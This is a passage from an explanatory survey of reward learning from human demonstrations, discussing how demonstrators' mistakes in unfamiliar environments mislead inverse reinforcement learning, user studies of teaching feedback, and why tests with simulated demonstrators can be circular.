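A learned bias is useful only if it carries over to the environment where the reward is unknown. Shah and colleagues assume that a demonstrator plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments, an assumption they call very strong. Shah told Filan that he could not define "the same way" formally. A planner that behaves sensibly in one environment and absurdly in another is technically still a single planner. In practice, Shah and colleagues use one network for all the environments and rely on its tendency to find simple patterns.

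Suppose a learner has trained only in ordinary rooms, and then sees a visitor step up in the room with the hidden walkway. If a learned planner takes the environment as an input and has learned that people plan well for the floor they are standing on, it will assign 69% probability to the sofa. A network that maps first steps straight to rewards, without the dynamics as an input, will assign 85% to the coffee, which is right only for visitors who haven't heard about the walkway. Both methods learned from the same ordinary rooms, and you can't tell from that data which one to trust.

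The designer could instead calibrate the learner on the walkway, by asking people to go to the coffee or the sofa and tallying their first steps. These people can't also serve as the demonstrators, because anyone who has ridden the walkway knows about it. Twenty coffee-seekers would give an estimate of the 85% rate with a standard error of about 8 percentage points. But the calibration goes out of date as people learn about the walkway. Once more than about two-thirds of coffee-seekers know about it, the calibrated learner will favour the sofa in the long run. Every new environment also needs its own calibration group, which uses some of the human time that environment design is supposed to save.

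### Limiting the loss instead of modelling the mistake

A designer who doesn't know how demonstrators go wrong may still be able to put an upper limit on the reward they lose. The method of Kim and colleagues, described earlier, needs only such a limit for each demonstrator, and keeps every reward function under which nobody exceeds their limit. Their grid-world experiment is unusually close to the problem of unfamiliar environments, though its demonstrators were simulated. The grid had 20 portals, and each demonstrator knew about only one and planned as if the rest didn't exist. When judged by the inferred reward, the policy that was best under the true reward fell short of the optimum by 0.39 with one demonstrator and by 0.04 with twenty. For a learner based on a Boltzmann-type model, the shortfall stayed at about 0.55.

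The improvement depends on the demonstrators having different gaps in their knowledge. If one of them uses the seventh portal, the learner can rule out reward functions that everyone else's detours leave open. Demonstrators who all missed the same walkway only repeat the same constraint.

Someone also has to set the limits. If they are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring the learner's performance, which is difficult when only the demonstrator knows what good performance is. The learner must also eventually act on one reward function from the set, and the method picks the one under which the demonstrators most outperform a deliberately poor policy. Suppose every visitor to the hall with two locking doors wants coffee but mixes up the doors, and the limits are loose enough to keep both goals in the set. Compared with choosing a door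 at random, the visitors score 4.5 higher if the goal is the sofa and 4.5 lower if it is coffee. The method therefore picks the sofa, which discards the caution of keeping both goals in the set.

### Practice with and without feedback

The simplest remedy for the walkway is to put up a sign or let people walk around first. But practice takes time, and people have to practise again whenever the learner changes the environment. In the lava maze described earlier, ED-BIRL needed three rounds of two walks each. Five minutes of practice in each maze would add 15 minutes to six short walks.

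Repetition alone may not help either. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, asked 36 workers at a plant nursery, none with a background in robotics, to teach a robot arm to pick plants from a tray of 100. After five minutes of practice guiding the arm, each taught the same task three times. The researchers measured efficiency as the share of plants the robot could then pick, divided by the number of demonstrations.

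| What people saw while teaching | Average efficiency | Efficiency in the third session |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.8% | 11.4% |
| The robot repeating the last demonstration | 13.9% | 11.9% |
| The robot trying plants they chose | 15.3% | 13.7% |
| The robot trying the four corners and the centre | 23.5% | 27.0% |

Overall, there was no significant improvement from session to session. People needed to see where the robot failed, and they were not good at choosing tests that would reveal its failures. But each test took about 25 seconds, so watching five added about two minutes to every demonstration, and the efficiency score does not include that time.

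Feedback takes less effort when a picture can replace the robot's movements. In another experiment, 30 novices guided a small robot through a flat maze, and a map showed which starting points the robot could now handle. Median efficiency was 13.4% with the map and 7.6% without it. Adding rules about where to demonstrate next made no significant difference.

In both experiments, the robot learned movements and the researchers knew what counted as success. A reward learner has only a current estimate of what the person wants, so it can show that estimate but can't colour its mistakes red.

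### Showing people what the learner expects

*Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) tested this kind of feedback with a learner that used IRL. In the study, 87 people taught a virtual character to sort objects into three bins. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects in an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. After doing a practice task and passing a quiz on these rules, participants chose objects to demonstrate. When feedback was on, the character went to the bin where it expected each object to go. The program then put the object in the correct bin.

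Feedback improved the results when the character started with a strong preference for the nearest bin, but made no difference when it had no initial preference. When the character could not perceive shape, feedback made the results worse, and people gave more examples before realising that the character could not learn the rule. Feedback still gave them a more accurate idea of what the character had failed to learn. Everyone taught without feedback first, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

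A learner that assumes everybody knows about the walkway is like the character that can't perceive shape. More demonstrations can't teach it that a visitor is mistaken, because its model of humans doesn't allow for false beliefs. Feedback might at least alert the visitor that something is wrong.

With feedback, people demonstrated more of the outer-ring objects that the character found difficult, so they were teaching more deliberately. This could not mislead the character, because it learned from where each object went, not from which object the person picked. A learner can therefore encourage teaching more safely when people teach by choosing the situation than when they teach by changing how they act in it. The people who paced back and forth over coloured tiles could not choose the situation.

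People can also misunderstand the feedback. When 17 students taught a real robot that looked at the bin it expected them to use, nine realised what the look meant. The others thought the robot was watching where the object came from or nodding to show it had understood. Only the nine who understood the look taught better with feedback. This comparison is tentative because the researchers divided a small group after the fact.

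Showing a prediction before someone acts carries a further risk in an unfamiliar environment. If an arrow shows that the learner expects a step to the right, a visitor who is unsure about the floor may follow it, and the learner will then count the step it suggested as evidence of what the visitor wants. It would be safer to wait until after the demonstration and tell the visitor, "You seem to want the sofa", so that they can object.

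### Comparing what people meant with what the learner learned

A learner can give more specific feedback if people say what they are trying to convey. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) had 150 people teach a virtual robot the ideas it needed for a sudoku-like puzzle. In each of up to 25 rounds, a participant showed the robot three tokens, such as three blue ones to teach the colour blue, and described the purpose in at most ten words. The robot learned only from the tokens, not the descriptions.

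One group of 50 people received feedback based on whether the robot had learned what they meant to teach, which a language model judged from their descriptions. A second group found out only whether the robot had learned anything, and a third received no feedback. On average, the first group taught the robot 10.5 of 13 ideas, the second 9.5 and the third 8.9.

The first group's advantage over the third is fairly clear (p = 0.003), but its advantage over the second only just reached significance in a one-sided test (t = 1.66), and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.10. The first group also didn't feel they understood the robot any better. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that they had a correct idea of how it learned was 2.1, compared with 2.2 and 2.3 in the other groups. All three groups were very frustrated, with averages above 4.

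Every participant had to describe their intentions, so the study can't show whether doing so helps by itself. But the description could be more useful to a reward learner than the feedback. A visitor who writes "going up to get coffee" and ends up on the sofa reveals both the goal and the mistake.

### Asking about what is missing

The learner can also explain what it doesn't know. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the reward depends on features φᵢ of a robot's path, such as its distance from a laptop or the tilt of a mug. The human model gives each feature its own rationality parameter:

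P(path) ∝ exp( Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(path) )

Here θᵢ is how much the person cares about feature i and βᵢ is how reliably they attended to it. The two appear only as a product, so the learner can't distinguish a person who forgot about the laptop from one who doesn't care about it. The learner looks for relevant features that vary widely between demonstrations, names them and asks for more demonstrations. It then gives the named features a high β in the new demonstrations and a low β in the old ones. The other features get a low β in the new demonstrations and a high β in the old ones.

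Twelve people guided a real robot arm to test three ways of asking. The table shows the average change in the quality of the robot's behaviour, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst available paths.

| How the robot asked | Change |
|---|---|
| Simply asked for more demonstrations | −0.018 |
| First showed what it would do | −0.016 |
| Named the feature it was unsure about | +0.021 |
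| Named the feature, but the learner kept the same β for all demonstrations | −0.017 |

The gain was small, and it disappeared when the learner ignored what it had told people to focus on. When the researchers applied the special weighting to all three ways of asking, the differences between them were no longer significant. Naming a feature also made people less consistent about the other features. An instruction can therefore improve one part of a demonstration while distorting another, so the learner has to take the instruction into account.

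The researchers always named the right feature, so the study did not test on people whether the method can identify it. The method would probably miss a consistent mistake, because it treats low variation in behaviour as a sign of careful attention, and behaviour hardly varies if every visitor steps onto the walkway. The researchers also told participants what the robot should prioritise. That is reasonable in a test, but if a designer did so in practice, the demonstrations would only reflect the designer's own expectations.

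### Checking what people understand

Asking people whether they understand an environment is unreliable, as the *Lunar Lander* players showed. It is more reliable to ask them to predict what will happen, with a question such as "Where will you be after one step up?" A question that mentions a moving floor gives the answer away. Feedback on how smoothly people move, like the advice for teleoperators described earlier, would not reveal this kind of misunderstanding.

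Researchers often require participants to pass a quiz before they continue, as Huang and colleagues did. A reward learner could lose useful evidence as a result, because once it knows who is mistaken about the walkway, it can learn more from their first steps than from those of visitors who pass. Excluding those who fail could also bias the sample toward people who often use the sofa, since they are more likely to know how the walkway works.

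The learner could instead use each visitor's answer as its model of how that visitor thinks the environment works. It should then let visitors take the first step before anyone explains the walkway, and watch what they do once they know how it works.

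## Simulated demonstrators and real participants

The main papers on choosing environments for IRL tested their methods on simulated demonstrators, not people. The papers differ in how closely these demonstrators resembled the learner's model of a human, and that resemblance determines what each test could have detected.

### Where the demonstrations came from

No person took part in Kleine Buening and colleagues' experiments, although they write of a "human expert". In the lava mazes, a Boltzmann-rational program generated the demonstrations, and the learner assumed a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. For the continuous maze and the simulated robots, a reinforcement learning algorithm trained a separate expert in each altered environment. These experts match the learner's formula less closely, but each had trained at length in its environment before demonstrating there, so none was unfamiliar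 with it.

Larian and colleagues' simulated teacher knows the dynamics of every training environment and never makes a mistake, and the learner treats everything the teacher conveys as certain. One of their measures is coverage, the share of available inequalities that the chosen feedback reveals. HSCOT reached full coverage in both test domains. Coverage fairly measures how well the method searches, but a teacher's mistakes could never lower it, because every available inequality is true by construction.

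In He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, the person has a different job. An engineer writes a reward function for a self-driving car, discovers a road where it leads to bad driving, and revises it. The method tries to find such roads early. It treats the reward the engineer writes, w̃, as a clue to the true reward w*:

P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp( β × true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M )

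M is the set of environments the engineer had in mind. An engineer who has only pictured dry roads may leave ice out of the reward function, and under this formula the omission is not evidence about whether ice matters. The method proposes the environment with the highest expected information gain, and the engineer revises the reward so that it works there too. To save computation, the method assumes when predicting that gain that the engineer's next answer will be exactly the true reward.

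The task was to merge into the left lane past two other cars and two traffic cones. The simulated engineers follow the same formula as the learner, but their β is 0.1 divided by the number of environments, while the learner assumes 1. The learner therefore overestimates their reliability at least tenfold. The proposed environments still led to better rewards than random environments or those with the cars and cones closest (p < 0.05). One proposed environment was a fairly empty road on which the car crashed.

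| Experiment | Source of the information | Learner's assumption | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleine Buening and colleagues, lava mazes | Boltzmann-rational program | Boltzmann-rational | Yes |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues, continuous tasks | Experts trained in each environment | Boltzmann-type | Roughly |
| Larian and colleagues | Teacher who never errs | No errors | Yes |
| He and Dragan, simulation | Program with β of 0.1 or less | Same formula, β = 1 | In form only |
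| He and Dragan, study | 14 robotics experts | Same formula | Unknown |

### Why a matched test is circular

If the demonstrator follows the human model that the learner assumes, and the true rewards are drawn from the learner's prior, Bayes' rule guarantees that the learner's confidence is justified on average. For example, the learner will be right in 90% of the cases where it is 90% sure. This is true of any human model, even an unrealistic one.

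Suppose a simulator and a learner both use a model in which visitors to the hall with two locking doors mistake each door for the other. Simulated coffee-seekers will nearly always go through the sofa door, the learner will infer that they want coffee, and with β at 1 it will be right 99.99% of the time. It will be right just as often if both use a model in which visitors know which door is which, so both tests succeed even though the two models can't both be true of the same visitors. Pairing the simulator from one test with the learner from the other would make the learner wrong 99.99% of the time.

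A matched test can still expose mistakes in the mathematics, the code or the search for environments. For example, Kleine Buening and colleagues included a continuous maze where the demonstrator could not move, so an expert would behave the same as anyone else. Their method avoided this maze in all five runs. If it had kept choosing the maze, they would have known something was wrong with the search.

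The circularity matters most when researchers compare designed environments with ordinary ones. In the earlier example with a 99% assumption, a matched simulation would make the designed environment look almost five times as informative as the familiar one. Running more such simulations would not reveal that real people's mistakes in the designed environment make the learner worse off.

### The case for simulation

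In a simulation, the researcher knows the true reward, an advantage that no study of people can fully match. Simulations are also easy to repeat. Larian and colleagues ran their whole procedure ten times in each domain, with 50 new environments each time. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested inferred rewards in 500 variants of a randomly generated problem.

Researchers can also give a simulated demonstrator one flaw at a time and vary its size. Hong and colleagues, for instance, stopped training their *Lunar Lander* demonstrators early, so that they were still learning the game. The less training the demonstrators had, the more their behaviour differed from the reward learner's model of them, and the larger the error in the inferred reward. Real beginners differ from experts in many ways, so a study of people could not easily isolate the effect of training.

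Simulations can test a learner's assumptions about demonstrators if the simulated demonstrators violate them. Chan and colleagues and Shah and colleagues gave their demonstrators biases that some of their learners did not account for, and those learners made mistakes. The mismatch in He and Dragan is milder, since it adds only random error and not a shared misunderstanding. However, such tests include only the mistakes that researchers thought of. For example, Milli and Dragan's teaching-aware learner beat the literal one only when the teachers were simulated.

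A language model could also stand in for a participant. Its choices would not come from the learner's formula, so they might include mistakes the researchers had not planned. But the researchers would have to describe the environment to the model. Mentioning the moving walkway would give the model information that visitors don't have, while leaving it out would mean the researchers had decided what the demonstrator believes, as in any other simulation. A model that can see and move around the room would avoid this problem, but researchers would still need to test people in the same room to find out whether they make the same mistakes as the model.

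### Asking about behaviour instead of watching it

A learner can also show people hypothetical behaviour and ask them to judge it, so they don't have to predict what the environment will do. For example, someone who sees a video of a visitor stepping up and riding to the sofa can judge that behaviour without already knowing about the walkway.

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method of this kind called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization). It first learns a model of how the environment works, then invents trajectories and asks the user to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral. It looks for four kinds of trajectory: ones it is unsure about, ones it thinks are very good, ones it thinks are very bad, and ones unlike any it has asked about. The second kind can reveal that the learner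 is giving high rewards to behaviour the user doesn't want. Each trajectory τ maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures how useful the question is and p is how probable the trajectory is according to the learned model. When λ is low, the questions can be informative but bizarre. When it is high, they are realistic but may miss the unusual cases that matter.

In one simulated task, an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. During training it started far from the trap and rarely came across it, but in the test it started nearby. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state without visiting any. It could do this because λ was zero, which allowed queries about a jump from the start to any point on the map. Methods that used only queries about behaviour in the training environment learned about none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

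In a car-racing game, realistic questions worked best. Reddy and colleagues note that users can find strange ones hard to interpret, and they had to restrict the search further because it kept producing incomprehensible videos. But all the users in these experiments were simulated and labelled behaviour with the true reward function, so the results can't show how often a person would misjudge a strange video or how much realism they would need.

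### Twenty contractors and three apples

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried ReQueST with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, a follow-up mostly from DeepMind. The agent had to collect three apples in a 3D arena seen from its own viewpoint, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version it could fall off the edge, and in another it had to avoid touching blocks that controlled its reward signal.

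The learner learned how the arena worked from roughly 15,000 recordings of twenty contractors, who each spent eight hours exploring it. It then generated short videos, and a contractor drew a curve under each one to show how good every moment was, from −1 to 1. The first 500 curves were for random behaviour, and the next 200 were for behaviour that the learner predicted would be especially good or bad. Drawing the curves took ten hours in total.

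In the arena with the edge, the finished agent ate two of the three apples on average. A standard reinforcement learning agent, which received the true rewards, ate all three but fell off more than 900 times while learning, even in the best case. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all by contractors. Rahtz and colleagues had not tried very hard to prevent these falls, and leaving out recordings of them made no significant difference to the finished agent's safety.

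In the follow-up, the original three labels worked much less well than the curves, and agents trained with them barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the first 500 videos showed an apple being eaten, so users had little to label "good". Perfect users would have had the same problem. The follow-up changed the environment and the type of feedback as well as the users, so comparing it with the original experiments can't isolate the effect of using real people.

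Some contractors made mistakes other than falling, such as standing nearly still or walking in a straight line for whole recordings. During one round, delays in the interface gave people mild motion sickness. Some of the curves were also wrong. The researchers found these by training a small reward model and checking the curves it fitted worst. They corrected the errors and repeated the process until they found no more problems.

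This procedure finds mistakes that disagree with the rest of the data. If a contractor had misunderstood the gate and marked it as dangerous every time, the model could have fitted those curves well, and the researchers might never have checked them. They could correct a curve only because they had told the contractors what to draw. If the curves had expressed the contractors' own preferences, nobody else could have said which were wrong.

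### The same method with simulated and real people

He and Dragan tested their method with 14 robotics experts from their own institution. The experts spent ten minutes getting used to the reward function's features, such as speed and distance from other cars, and then designed rewards over four rounds. They watched how the car drove under their rewards on each newly proposed road. As in the simulation, the proposed roads led to better results than random or crowded ones, this time measured by how many basic driving rules the car broke.

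This is encouraging, but it provides little evidence about demonstrators in unfamiliar environments. The experts never drove the car, and a planning algorithm worked out the route. They could therefore avoid the false beliefs, short plans and clumsy control that affect demonstrations, although people who are not roboticists might find it harder to adjust numerical weights. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, had addressed part of that difficulty by letting people write a separate reward for each environment and inferring a common one. They ran user studies with a grid world and a robot arm, and He and Dragan cite the paper as evidence that the approach is less of a burden.

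Hong and colleagues also applied one method to both simulated biases and data from people. However, the demonstrator in their human test was a policy that imitated their *Lunar Lander* players, and the most accurate human model they gave the learner was that same policy. When the learner used that model, the test was as circular as a simulation. The researchers also gave the players simpler controls than the simulated demonstrators had, to make the game intuitive.

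### Scoring a reward that only the person knows

Researchers who work with real people most often assign the reward themselves, so that they can check the inferred reward against it. Hong and colleagues required players to land on a particular pad, and Rahtz and colleagues required contractors to draw higher curves the closer the agent was to an apple.

The weakness of assigning rewards is that participants may also care about other things. Suppose a participant has to fetch coffee for points, and walks around a rug because they dislike stepping on rugs in their shoes. A learner that correctly infers this dislike will score worse for it, since the official reward doesn't include rugs. Assigned rewards can also be wrong. An agent that followed the contractors' curves perfectly would have walked up to an apple and stayed there, so the researchers had to program a separate bonus for eating it.

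Another approach is to set aside some of the person's choices and test whether the inferred reward predicts them. This works with preferences that nobody assigned, but a learner can score well by treating mistakes as preferences. On the hidden walkway, a learner that estimates β infers that visitors want the sofa and predicts that 85% of them will go up. That prediction will be exactly right for held-out visitors to the same room. In the ordinary room, the same learner would predict that only 5% go up, when 85% do. The held-out choices therefore have to come from a different environment, preferably one that people understand.

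Even then, a reward model that predicts feedback accurately may not produce a useful reward. Rahtz and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on held-out curves was a fairly poor guide to the agent's performance. They think one reason is that the videos did not cover all the situations the agent ended up in.

Researchers can also judge the behaviour that an inferred reward produces. He and Dragan counted violations of seven rules, such as those against colliding, speeding or leaving the road, and asked the experts to rate the car's driving. Some of the driving that the experts rated worst broke none of these rules, including cases where the car narrowly missed a collision.

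Ratings seem especially suitable for unfamiliar environments, because a visitor who wanted coffee can tell that a robot has fetched the wrong thing without understanding the walkway. But ratings cover only the situations the person sees. If two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in those situations, the researcher has to show the person another situation to tell them apart, and it may be just as unfamiliar as the one used for the demonstration.
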